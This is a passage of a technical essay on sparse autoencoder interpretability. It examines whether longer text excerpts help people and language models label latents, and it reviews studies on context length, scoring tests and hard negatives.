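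The scale probably favoured fuzzing, because a label earned the top mark by describing the tokens' activation. Like the 14-point rubric of Bricken and colleagues, it also barely penalised a label for leaving out context that the excerpts didn't show.

### What a low score means

Paulo and Belrose wrote in the earlier version of their paper that a latent is "clearly uninterpretable" if the evaluator does no better than guessing on it. The ICLR version changes this to "probably uninterpretable just by looking at activating contexts". The second wording is safer because a latent can get a low score for several reasons.

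A latent may have no clear meaning. Some latents fire on a mixture of things that no person would group together, and more text would not help people interpret them.

A 32-token excerpt may also leave out the text that the latent is responding to. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a latent could learn to respond to something up to 2,048 tokens back, but the excerpt shows at most 31 tokens before the activating one. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token excerpts to work badly for latents that are active over longer stretches of text, and left those latents for future work.

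Weak activation is another possible cause. In the intruder study, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top activation decile than in the bottom one. People still did better than chance in the low deciles, where accuracy for the most interpretable latents stayed above 75%.

In a variant tested on Llama 3.1 70B, all five excerpts activated the latent, and the intruder came from a different decile from the other four. When the four came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, Llama found the intruder 51% of the time, so weak examples often look different from strong ones. When the four were weak and the intruder was strong, accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. The weak examples may vary so much that one of them looks more out of place than the strong one.

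The latent may also be easier to identify from the words it promotes, like the reputation latent mentioned earlier. EleutherAI describes another, in Pythia, that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, and promotes "she", "her" and "herself". A rater who sees only marked commas and prepositions has little evidence of what the latent represents. More of the preceding text might help, for example if it showed that each passage was about a woman.

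Finally, the score may be low by chance. There were few trials, and the score also depends on which excerpts the researchers happened to draw. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated their scoring with a new random draw of examples, consistent differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. These scores came from a model rather than a person, but a person who sees a small random sample of excerpts faces the same problem.

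The intruder scores alone can't separate a latent with no clear meaning from one whose cue lies outside the excerpt. Leaving chance aside, suppose the share of trials in which a rater recognises the pattern is

$$q = m \cdot c(L) \cdot s(d)$$

$m$ is how recognisable the latent is when the rater can see everything relevant, $c(L)$ is the share of trials in which excerpts of length $L$ contain the cue, and $s(d)$ is the effect of activation strength in decile $d$. Two latents at high activation, where $s(d) = 1$, can get the same score for different reasons. The first fires on a mix of unrelated text, and a rater recognises something in it a quarter of the time however long the excerpts are ($m = 0.25$, $c = 1$). The second has a clear meaning, but only a quarter of trials at 32 tokens include the cue ($m = 1$, $c = 0.25$). Both have $q = 0.25$ and score 40%. If longer excerpts included the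 second latent's cue in three-quarters of trials, its score would rise to 80%, while the first latent's would stay at 40%.

Paulo and Belrose varied the decile, so their results give some evidence about $s(d)$. That evidence is ambiguous, because a latent might fire weakly where the cue is far back, and its low-decile excerpts would then be missing the cue more often. They kept $L$ at 32 tokens throughout, so their results don't show how $c(L)$ changes with length. The human labels and ratings in the work of Paulo and colleagues don't show this either, because their comparison of 16, 32 and 64 tokens used labels written by a model. About 15 of the 105 latents in the intruder study scored below 30%. Repeating the trials for those latents with longer cuts of the same passages, and with raters who had not seen the short ones, would show how many scored low only because the excerpts left out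 the cue.

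## Which latents need more text than a short excerpt shows?

A longer excerpt can make a latent easier to interpret only if the short one leaves out text that makes the latent fire. Some latents respond to a single word, so a rater hardly needs the text around it. Others respond to something that appeared once, a hundred tokens earlier. A few respond to things that no excerpt shows, however long. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on language models and their latents, without human raters.

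### From one word to a whole document

The simplest latents fire on one token wherever it occurs. Bricken and colleagues found many of these in SAEs with few latents, including one for the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". In SAEs with more latents, they found many separate "P" latents, each firing in a different context. One of their SAEs has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different kinds of text. A rater could identify the single "P" latent in a smaller SAE from the highlighted tokens alone, but would need the surrounding text to tell apart the "P" latents in a larger one. Raters are therefore likely to need longer excerpts for larger SAEs, at least for latents that fire on common tokens.

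Some latents depend on a short phrase. One in the same study predicts the "19" in "COVID-19" from a cue only a token or two long.

For more distant causes, attention layers are a good place to look, because they bring in information from earlier tokens. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of these layers and traced activations back to the positions they came from. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum over the current token and earlier ones. If the weights are held fixed and constants are left out, the activation of latent $i$ at position $k$, before the ReLU, is therefore a sum of contributions from each position $s$:

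$$\sum_{s \le k} \sum_h A^{h}_{k,s}\,\bigl(w_{i,h} \cdot v^{h}_{s}\bigr)$$

$A^{h}_{k,s}$ is the weight that $h$, one of the layer's attention heads, gives to position $s$, $v^{h}_{s}$ is the vector the head copies from that position, and $w_{i,h}$ is the part of the latent's encoder that reads from that head. A large contribution from a position means that information came from there, but that position may have received it from an earlier one.

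One traced latent is active inside questions that begin with "Which". That word accounts for over half of the variation in the latent's activation, and over 95% when the activation is strong. The latent is usually active only until the question ends, so a 32-token excerpt will normally include the word "Which".

Latents that respond to repeated sequences are harder to interpret from a short excerpt. One fires when "board" should come next because the same pair of tokens appeared earlier. For example, if a text has already mentioned a blackboard, the latent fires on the next "black". The first "blackboard" may be too far back to appear in the excerpt. The highlighted tokens may also have little in common, because the latent can fire on "chalk" or any other token that came before "board" earlier in the text.

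The list of promoted output words would help, since "board" is at the top, but a rater who relied on it might wrongly write "words that come before 'board'". Kissane and colleagues tested that explanation with a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the latent didn't fire. It did fire when they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard. The same SAE, trained on a two-layer model, has 586 latents that appear to be of this kind, about 5% of those that ever fire. An automatic check of their behaviour confirmed 450 of them.

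Some latents in GPT-2 Small fire only when at least two tokens in a row have appeared before, as in "A B C … A B", where C should come next. Kissane and colleagues call this long-prefix induction. "Long" refers to the length of the match, and the first occurrence may be near or far. They found these latents by examining attention head 5.1, and then tested the head itself. When they replaced one of the two matching tokens with a random one, the head's average attention to the earlier C fell from 0.55 to 0.05. A neighbouring head, 5.5, which needs only one matching token, still averaged 0.43. To tell long-prefix latents from those that need only one matching token, a rater would have to see both occurrences and compare them token by token.

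Latents for a topic or a type of document can also activate because of words much earlier in the text. Kissane and colleagues describe one that fires on text about pets, often for almost its whole length. Earlier words such as "dog" and "veterinary" account for most of its activation, and for over 90% when the activation is strong. In a short excerpt, the highlighted token might be "the", and the last pet word might come well before the excerpt starts.

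Even so, a rater has a better chance with the pet latent than with the "board" latent, because a text about pets keeps mentioning them. Suppose one token in 20 is a pet word. A 32-token excerpt with the activating token in the middle shows about 16 earlier tokens that could have caused the firing. The chance that at least one is a pet word is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, so about 11 of 20 excerpts would show a possible cause, and about 16 would have a pet word somewhere in them. For the "board" latent, suppose "blackboard" appeared once earlier and was equally likely to be at any of the 127 preceding positions. Only about one excerpt in eight would include it. Real repetitions are probably closer together, but a rater who can't see "blackboard" has no other clue.

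A small number of latents respond to position in the text. EleutherAI measured how much each latent's firing in GPT-2 depends on the token's position, and found that these latents make up less than 0.1% of any layer and are more common in the early layers. An excerpt from the middle of a document doesn't show this pattern. A longer excerpt would help only if it reached the beginning of the document, but printing the token's position next to each excerpt would help without lengthening the excerpt.

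Sometimes a rater can't interpret a latent because they can't read the text it fires on. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. One fires more on letters and another more on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. They worked out that it fires on strings that encode ordinary text, and confirmed this by decoding the examples. Without a decoder, a rater couldn't see this pattern even in a very long excerpt.

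### A latent for "motion"

The following example is invented. It shows how a label can leave out a distant cue and still get an almost perfect score.

Suppose a latent fires on the word "motion" only in court transcripts, and the text that identifies the document as a transcript is 150 tokens back. Raters who see 32-token excerpts with "motion" highlighted would probably notice that the word has its legal sense, as in "motion to dismiss", but they couldn't tell from this whether the source was a transcript or a news report about a trial, so their label would be too broad.

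Suppose also that a tenth of all uses of "motion" are in court transcripts. The label's recall, the share of the latent's firings that it predicts, is 100%. Its precision, the share of its predictions that are correct, is only 10%, because the other nine tenths of uses don't activate the latent.

A scorer could test the label on 100 excerpts that activate the latent and 100 that don't, answering "yes" whenever an excerpt contains "motion". If the word makes up one token in 10,000, a random 32-token excerpt contains it about 0.3% of the time. When the non-activating excerpts are random, the scorer therefore gets nearly all of them right, along with all the activating ones, for an accuracy of 99.8%. When they are hard negatives, taken from other documents that also use "motion", it gets every one of them wrong and its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

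Correcting the label is not enough to fix this. With 32-token test excerpts, a scorer who knows that the latent fires only in court transcripts can't tell which excerpts come from one. The test excerpts have to reach the cue as well:

| Label | Test excerpts | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'motion'" | 32 tokens | 99.8% | 50% |
| "'motion' in court transcripts" | 32 tokens | 99.8% if the scorer accepts every "motion" | 50% |
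| "the word 'motion'" | 320 tokens | 98.4% | 50% |
| "'motion' in court transcripts" | 320 tokens | 100% | 100% |

The right label and the wrong one get the same scores on the short test excerpts, so a researcher who lengthened only the excerpts used for labelling could get a better label and see no improvement in the score.

The hundred or more latents for "the" show that real latents can be this specific. The problem with random negatives is also real, because Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data.

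An experiment by EleutherAI hints at how common such labels are. EleutherAI gave a language model 300 labels for GPT-2 latents and asked it to write ten examples for each that would activate the latent. A model given only "the word 'motion'" would probably write sentences about planets or slow-motion replays, which would not activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the 300 labels, the examples failed to activate the latent. The labels may have left out essential context, but the model may also have been bad at writing examples.

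### Putting the token among random words

EleutherAI also tested directly whether a latent needs any context. It selected latents with 20 or fewer different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. For each of those tokens, it made two sequences, each containing the token and 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary. It then ran the sequences through GPT-2 and the SAE and counted how often the latent still fired.

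A latent for "P" in any context would fire on nearly all of its scrambled sequences, while the "motion" latent would fire on none. If a latent fires on more than, say, 90% of them, a rater can probably label it from the highlighted tokens alone.

EleutherAI ran the test on a random sample of 1,000 latents from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2. A substantial share of those in the earlier layers fired regardless of context. EleutherAI also looked for latents that fire after particular tokens, using a limit of 20 different preceding tokens, and found only a handful.

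The test takes little compute, but it gives only a rough answer. It counts any activation above zero, so a latent that fires weakly on a word everywhere and strongly in one context could pass as independent of context. And if a latent fails, the test doesn't show how far back its cue was.

### Cutting away the earlier text

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how much preceding text a neuron needs, using a method that also applies to latents. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, each 1,024 tokens long, and found the token with the highest activation in each. They then removed all the other tokens and added the earlier ones back one at a time, nearest first, until the neuron reached at least half its original activation.

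In the notation used earlier for latents, where $g_i(t_1, \ldots, t_k)$ is the activation on token $t_k$ given the text up to that point, the method finds the smallest number of earlier tokens $a$ for which

$$g_i(t_{k-a}, \ldots, t_k) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_i(t_1, \ldots, t_k)$$

The value of $a$ is zero for a latent that fires on one word wherever it appears, and about 150 for the "motion" latent. A 32-token excerpt centered on the activating token contains enough text to activate the latent only when $a$ is about 16 or less. By recording $a$ for many examples of a latent, a researcher could estimate how often an excerpt of a given length would include the cue.

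Foote and colleagues then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time with a padding token to see which ones mattered. One neuron in the fifth of the model's six layers responds to the end of "category: reptiles", but also depends on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae, a gecko family. As the researchers varied how much earlier text the model was given, the neuron's activation jumped at each "idae". A rater who saw only "category: reptiles" would miss this dependence.

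The value of $a$ is easy to misread. A latent can reach half its activation on one cue and depend on a more distant one for the rest. Cutting the text also moves every remaining token closer to the beginning, which can change the activation of latents that respond to position. Finally, $a$ measures how much text the language model needs, and a person may need more, for example to recognise a subject that the model identifies from one technical term.

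Gao and colleagues adapted the method to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small. They looked for the shortest piece of text, ending at the activating token, that kept at least half the activation. They also added a padding token at the beginning to test whether position mattered. The resulting patterns predicted latents best in SAEs with many latents and few active at once. But the texts were only 64 tokens long, so the method could not have found a cue further back.

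### Differences between layers

Foote and colleagues applied their method to every neuron in a six-layer model. They also removed earlier text step by step for 100 neurons in each layer. Neurons in later layers needed much more preceding text, on average, to reach their full activation.

Their attempts to predict when neurons fire show a similar trend. A simple rule predicted that a neuron would fire on any token that had made it fire before, whatever the context. They compared this with the patterns from Neuron to Graph, which include context. The table gives the precision of the simple rule and the F1 score of the patterns, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

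| Layer | Precision, token only | F1 score, token and context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The token alone became a worse predictor of whether a neuron would fire in later layers, with 45% of predicted firings correct in the first layer and 20% in the last. Patterns that included context also became worse predictors, which Foote and colleagues attribute to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts that many different words can express. A rater might not be able to interpret these neurons even with more text.

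Kissane and colleagues read the top ten latents for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found a less regular trend across its twelve layers. In the first four layers, most latents respond to single tokens or pairs of tokens, although some track longer contexts. Latents in the middle layers are more complex and respond to grammatical constructions and to concepts such as reasoning or justification. In the last layer, latents respond mainly to grammatical patterns again.

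Two of the paper's authors also rated 30 random latents from each layer. For each latent, they saw the 20 strongest examples, weaker ones, and the earlier tokens that had contributed most to each activation. They judged 97% of the latents interpretable in the first layer, 60% in the ninth and 63% in the last. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 latents per layer. The 95% confidence interval is 82% to nearly 100% for the first layer and 41% to 77% for the ninth. The decline is probably real, but missing context may not be the cause, since these raters could see where much of the information came from.

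Early layers can also contain units that respond to distant text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's weights and a single sample text to find neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. The method found hundreds of these neurons in the first layer. Raters who saw only short excerpts for every early-layer unit would therefore lack the text they need to interpret some of them.

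How much text a latent needs may also depend on which part of the layer it comes from. *Gemma Scope* includes SAEs for attention layers and for MLP layers, which process each position separately. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the attention SAE's reconstruction error rises with position in the text and levels off after about 100 tokens. The MLP SAE's error peaks at around the tenth token and then slowly declines. The researchers suggest that attention is most useful for tracking distant text, while MLP layers do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short phrases. If so, 32-token excerpts should suit MLP latents better than attention latents. Reconstruction error is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures how well the SAE copies the activations and doesn't measure what a person can recognise.

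### Text the model never read

A longer excerpt can reveal what caused a latent to activate only if the language model processed that text. Gao and colleagues list their 64-token context as a limitation because it may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. The limit affects which latents the SAE learns as well as which activations the researchers recorded. An SAE trained only on activations from 64-token texts gets no training signal for a latent whose cue is 150 tokens back.

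Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on 128-token texts, so they could not have found the "motion" latent either. Neuronpedia built its page for one of their GPT-2 latents, labelled "words related to mathematical concepts and structures", from 36,864 texts of 128 tokens each. A tool could add earlier paragraphs from the original documents to the page, but a rater who found a pattern in them would be explaining the latent by text that wasn't in the model's input.

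Short texts can also keep a latent from firing at all. In the large SAE that Paulo and colleagues ran on texts of two lengths, the share of latents that never fired fell from 15% at 256 tokens to 5% at 1,024. But most of the latents that fired only on the longer texts could also fire on short ones, given the right documents, because only 1% of latents never fired on 256-token texts from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

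So at most roughly 1% of latents can't fire within 256 tokens, and the true share may be lower because some latents may just fire rarely. The share that needs a long text to be understood could be much larger, because a latent that responds to a distant cue may also fire occasionally in short texts for some other reason.

The choice of documents also affects how many examples a rater can see. On the first corpus, with 256-token texts, 30% of the latents fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 15% on the Pile. In a smaller SAE with about 16,000 latents, the figure was around 10% on the first corpus. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more latents specific to its training data. For such a latent, a researcher might gain more by finding suitable documents than by lengthening the excerpts.

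### Running an SAE on longer text

Recording activations on longer texts may not be reliable, because an SAE may not work properly beyond the text length used in its training. For example, SAEs for GPT-2 Small trained on 128-token texts worked as expected for about the first 128 positions of 1,024-token texts. After that, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents rose steeply. Replacing the model's own activations with the SAE's output at these later positions also made the model worse at predicting the next token.

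The early layers had the worst problems. The SAE at the input to the first layer worked well only up to its training length, while the one after the last layer kept working well up to about 200 tokens.

An SAE for an early layer of Pythia-70M did not break down in this way, although it too was trained on texts of at most 128 tokens. One possible reason is that the two models represent position differently. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, so training on 128-token texts never exposes an SAE to the vectors for later positions. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which act inside the attention calculation and add no such vector. The Pythia SAE was also trained on texts of varying length, which may have helped. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Position vectors also may not fully explain why the GPT-2 SAE broke down, since they make up only a small part of the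 activations in GPT-2's later layers.

The extra active latents would be a serious problem for raters. If a researcher wanted 256-token excerpts for GPT-2 and recorded the activations on 1,024-token texts with one of these SAEs, many of the highlighted tokens would come from positions where the SAE is failing. A latent with a clear meaning could then look like a random mixture, and the longer excerpts would get lower ratings for a reason unrelated to how much text people need.

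Newer SAEs trained on longer texts seem to work better on long texts. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024-token texts and ran them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. These changes are small for texts eight times as long, but they are averages over all latents, and a latent with a distant cue could be among those that changed most. SAEs trained on 1,024-token texts also could not learn latents whose cues always lie further back than that. The researchers expected a little further training on long texts to improve the results, but had not yet tried it.

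## Do longer excerpts produce better labels?

No study appears to have shown people the same SAE latents at different excerpt lengths, so we have no direct evidence on whether longer excerpts help human raters. The closest evidence is from language models, and almost all of it comes from one comparison, in which Paulo and colleagues had a model write labels from excerpts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. The labels scored about the same at 16 and 32 tokens and slightly worse at 64. But the longer excerpts probably also made the scoring tests harder, so the comparison doesn't settle the question even for models.

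### Labels from 16, 32 and 64 tokens

Paulo and colleagues tested changes to their method on more than 500 latents from a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each latent, normally from 40 activating excerpts. It also scored each label, using 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

Besides fuzzing and detection, they computed an embedding score. A small embedding model turns the label and each test excerpt into vectors, and the score is the chance that a random activating excerpt is closer to the label than a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on all three scores. The medians were:

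| Excerpt length | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

At 32 tokens, the middle half of the latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing, 0.63 and 0.85 on detection, and 0.57 and 0.80 on embedding. Scores therefore vary far more between latents than the median scores do between excerpt lengths. The range given for fuzzing at 64 tokens, 0.64 to 0.64, is a misprint.

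Paulo and colleagues write that slightly changing the length of the excerpts "doesn't matter much" for typical latents, setting aside those that are active over long stretches of text. This fairly describes the step from 16 to 32 tokens, but the fall in detection from 0.74 to 0.70 is harder to dismiss. If scores vary as much at 64 tokens as at 32, and each median comes from 500 latents, the difference between two medians has a standard error of about 0.013. The fall in detection is three times that, while the fall in fuzzing is less than twice its standard error and could be chance.

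The same paper reports that showing the explainer more examples raises scores slightly, with the median fuzzing score rising from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40. By that standard, a fall of 0.04 should count as a decline.

### Longer excerpts, longer tests

Lower scores at 64 tokens need not mean worse labels, because the excerpts used to test the labels may have been longer too. According to the documentation of delphi, the library that grew out of this work, a single setting fixes the length of the excerpts used to write labels and to test them, including the random non-activating ones. The documentation of an earlier version, *sae auto interp*, describes the same arrangement. Unless Paulo and colleagues departed from it for this comparison, the scorer judged the 64-token labels on 64-token excerpts and the 16-token labels on 16-token ones.

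The comparison therefore changed two things at once. Let $S(a, b)$ be the median score of labels written from $a$-token excerpts and tested on $b$-token excerpts. The published scores are $S(16,16)$, $S(32,32)$ and $S(64,64)$. The effect of giving the explainer more text is

$$S(64, 32) - S(32, 32)$$

and the paper does not report $S(64,32)$. Anyone with the original labels could compute it by testing all three sets on the same excerpts.

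The size of the drop on each test is consistent with the tests having become harder. In detection, a longer passage gives the label more chances to match by accident. Suppose a label accidentally matches one ordinary token in 350. A random non-activating excerpt then contains an accidental match about 9% of the time at 32 tokens and 17% at 64. Since half of the test excerpts are non-activating, accuracy falls by about four percentage points, enough to account for the whole observed drop. But the same arithmetic predicts a fall of about two points between 16 and 32 tokens, and detection accuracy didn't change there. Either something offset that fall, perhaps more useful context, or accidental matches are only part of the explanation.

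The drop was smaller in fuzzing, where the scorer judges only the highlighted tokens. Only the embedding score fell at both steps. A passage's embedding reflects all of its text, so a single activating token probably counts for less in a longer passage.

### Benefits the comparison could have missed

The longest excerpts were still only a quarter as long as the 256-token texts given to Gemma. A latent like the "board" one has a cue that is equally likely to be at any of the 127 positions before the activating token. If the activating token can be anywhere in the excerpt, a 32-token excerpt includes the cue 12% of the time, and a 64-token excerpt still includes it only 25% of the time.

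A median over hundreds of latents can also hide a large benefit to a few of them. Suppose 5% of latents need the extra text, and their detection scores rise from well below the median to well above it. If scores are spread as they were at 32 tokens, the median rises by only about 0.02, and a slightly harder test for the other latents would cancel that out. Results broken down by how far back each latent's cue lies would be much more informative, and the method of Foote and colleagues could measure those distances.

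The non-activating text was random, which made any benefit from longer excerpts even harder to detect. As with the "motion" latent, adding the right context to a label improves its score on such a test by almost nothing.

Finally, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024. Paulo and colleagues expected longer excerpts to require either fewer examples or a much more powerful model. Such models now exist, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with one.

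### A fixed amount of reading

Llama probably saw 40 excerpts at every length, so it had twice as much text at 64 tokens as at 32. When reading time or money is limited, using longer excerpts means using fewer of them. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens total 1,280 tokens, or about 960 words, the same amount of text as five excerpts of 256 tokens.

The table shows what this does for the latent with a cue somewhere in the preceding 127 tokens:

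| Tokens per excerpt | Excerpts in 1,280 tokens | Share that show the cue | Number that show the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 6% | 5 |
| 32 | 40 | 12% | 5 |
| 64 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| 128 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 256 | 5 | 75% | 4 |

The reader sees the cue about five times whatever the excerpt length, but it looks like a pattern when it appears in five of ten long excerpts and like a coincidence in five of 40 short ones. For this latent, longer excerpts are worth using even if that means showing fewer of them.

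For a latent that fires on one word, a shorter list of excerpts only makes the label worse. Going from 40 excerpts to 10 lowers the median fuzzing score by about 0.03, which suggests that the extra context in 128-token excerpts would have to raise it by 0.03 to compensate. Using more than 40 shows no similar gain. With 60 excerpts the medians were 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.73 for detection, both 0.01 lower than with 40. A reader who now sees 40 excerpts could therefore probably do without a few of them with little effect on the label, but nobody has tested five, and five excerpts can't include one from each activation decile.

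The choice of excerpts given to the explainer can matter more than their number or length. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to food, often leftovers. Given randomly chosen excerpts, the explainer wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection. Given the excerpts with the strongest activations, it wrote a label about food, which scored 0.89 on excerpts from the whole range of activations. With this label, the scorer could therefore usually recognise the food even in weakly activating excerpts. The first label was bad because the explainer missed the topic, and longer excerpts from the same passages might not have helped.

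The missing evidence can also be in passages that were never sampled. The automated agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) tests a latent by putting candidate words into short templates. One latent responded most strongly overall to "endforeach", a programming keyword that closes a loop, but none of its examples on Neuronpedia contained that word. For another latent, the agent found words for location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew that were also absent from the stored examples. The agent found these words by testing more candidates, with very little text around each.

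### What else comes in with the extra text

Longer excerpts contain more material unrelated to the latent, and some of it will recur by chance. Suppose 30% of 32-token excerpts mention a person by name. The chance that 40 such excerpts all do is practically zero. If names are spread evenly through the text, 94% of 256-token excerpts contain one. The chance that every excerpt contains a name is then 74% for a set of five and 9% for a set of 40, so an explainer looking for what five long excerpts share would usually find "mentions of people". A careful reader discounts names because they are common, but subtler regularities, such as a formal tone, are easier to mistake for the latent's meaning.

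*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) has an example of this kind of error, involving a latent that seems to stand for whatever a passage is about. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the latent as references to violence, death and other negative events when given five examples from the same context, and as "a specific, named concept or entity within a broader category" when given five from different contexts. The second label is vague but probably closer to the truth. The experiment varied where the examples came from, not how long they were, but a researcher who replaces many short excerpts with a few long ones also draws on fewer contexts.

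Extra text may also distract from the highlighted token. In 2024, EleutherAI gave explainer models additional information, such as activation strengths and promoted output words, and asked them to reason step by step. Scores didn't improve significantly, and the models tended to "overthink and focus on extraneous information". EleutherAI suspected this was partly due to the size of the models, which it ran in compressed form. Longer excerpts add a different kind of information, so they might not have the same effect, and a newer model might handle both better.

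Some latents, however, depend on text that a short excerpt leaves out. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) labelled latents from 31-token excerpts and found lower scores for latents that fire on many different tokens or fire repeatedly within a text. Topic latents do both, and 31 tokens may be too few to show the topic. But latents that respond to a mixture of unrelated things also fire on many different tokens, so the result would look much the same even if longer excerpts didn't help.

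*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs in which each latent has its own timescale. Its slow latents follow a subject, such as cosmology or cancer research, through a whole passage. The printed examples all have automated scores above 0.85, so models can label at least some slow latents well. The evaluation used a "context length of 1024 tokens", which could refer to the excerpts given to the explainer or the text given to the language model. The authors chose the examples, so the scores don't show how well models can label slow latents in general.

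### Lengths and hard negatives in recent pipelines

Several pipelines from 2025 and 2026 use other lengths, but none of the papers compares its chosen length with another. Kurochkin and colleagues take 15 tokens on either side of the activating one. *SAE Interprets MoE* uses 64-token windows. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer documents and instructs it to look at the text before the marked tokens as well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows only the activating token and up to 32 tokens before it, so every token in the excerpt could have contributed to the activation.

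| Pipeline | Text per example | Activating examples for each label | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurochkin and colleagues | 31 tokens | 16 | Non-activating text in the tests |
| *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Documents | 10 | 10 non-activating documents in the prompt |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | 64 tokens | 10 | Output words and the latent's layer in the prompt |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 33 tokens | Up to 30 | Random text and hard negatives in the tests |

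The pipeline with 64-token windows shows the explainer ten examples. Of the two with windows about half as long, one shows 16 and the other up to 30. The three pipelines that give a length in tokens therefore all show the explainer less text than the 1,280 tokens Paulo and colleagues use. As with the human studies, the number of examples varies along with their length, so the scores can't show the effect of length alone.

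Such a comparison could be worth running with hard negatives, which are excerpts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 of these. Paulo and colleagues had suggested this approach, noting that many existing labels don't distinguish between such neighbours. For example, many latents fire on "the", and an excerpt from a neighbour of one of these will often have the right word in the wrong kind of text.

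Delphi can now also find hard negatives by searching for non-activating excerpts that are close in overall meaning to the activating ones. With this option on, Delphi also gives the explainer some of these excerpts for writing the label, up to 5 alongside 15 activating excerpts in the documented example. This is a useful safeguard for long excerpts, because a coincidental pattern such as names will usually appear in the non-activating text too. For future work, Kurochkin and colleagues propose the simpler method of collecting passages that contain the latent's usual tokens but don't activate it.

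### From language models to people

Some of the evidence from models applies directly to people. Neither people nor models can find a cue that the excerpt leaves out, so the shares in the reading-budget table are the same for both. People and strong models also largely agree about which latents are interpretable at 32 tokens, and their labels earn similar scores. Doubling the excerpt length would probably not help people greatly with ordinary latents if it left models no better off.

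The drawbacks of extra text are less likely to carry over to people. A model takes in 40 excerpts of 64 tokens in a single prompt, while a person has to scroll through them and remember what they read. But a person can look at the coloured word first and read further back only when they need more context, so they can skip much of a long excerpt. These differences have opposite effects, and neither has been measured. A model may also recognise the source of a passage from a few technical words that mean nothing to most people, who would then need more text to reach the same label.

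The question is also hard to answer from scores, because a model-run test may not measure what a person would gain from longer excerpts. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, had interpretability experts label latents in Gemma 2 2B. The experts could try their own prompts and amplify a latent to see what it did to the output. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored their labels on 27 latents, the labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for labels from delphi.

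Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider the experts' labels better by their own criteria, which include covering weak activations and stating clear limits. The experts wrote with those criteria in mind, so this judgment isn't independent, but one example strongly supports it. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. An excerpt that contains "so far" fits both labels, so most of the gap must come from how the scorer applied the longer one.

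If longer excerpts lead people to write labels with more conditions, a scorer like this one could give those labels lower scores for being more accurate. Longer labels don't always score lower, though. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) kept the excerpts the same and asked a model to label 2,240 latents in at most 15, 30 or 60 words. As the limit increased, accuracy on a strict ranking test rose from 57.3% to 58.9% and then 60.2%. However, a model wrote these labels, and those written under the 60-word limit averaged only about 35 words.

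The comparison of 16, 32 and 64 tokens suggests that doubling a 32-token excerpt would not help human raters much with ordinary latents. It is little evidence about 256-token excerpts or latents with distant cues, where people have the most to gain. A test on people would need to vary the excerpts they label from, keep the test excerpts the same and long enough to show the cue, and include hard negatives. People should also apply some of the labels, since a model may fail to use a qualification that a person would find easy to use.

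## What happened when other studies varied how much people were shown?

Researchers in other fields have tested how people's judgements change with the amount of material they see. Some changed the number of words around an ambiguous word, and others showed a comment or a translated sentence with and without the text around it. For image models, researchers changed the reference images that people used to predict a unit's response. In the text experiments, people knew what they had to decide, such as whether a comment was toxic. Someone rating a latent has to work out what the category is, so the results only partly apply to latents.

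### Neighbouring words and word meanings

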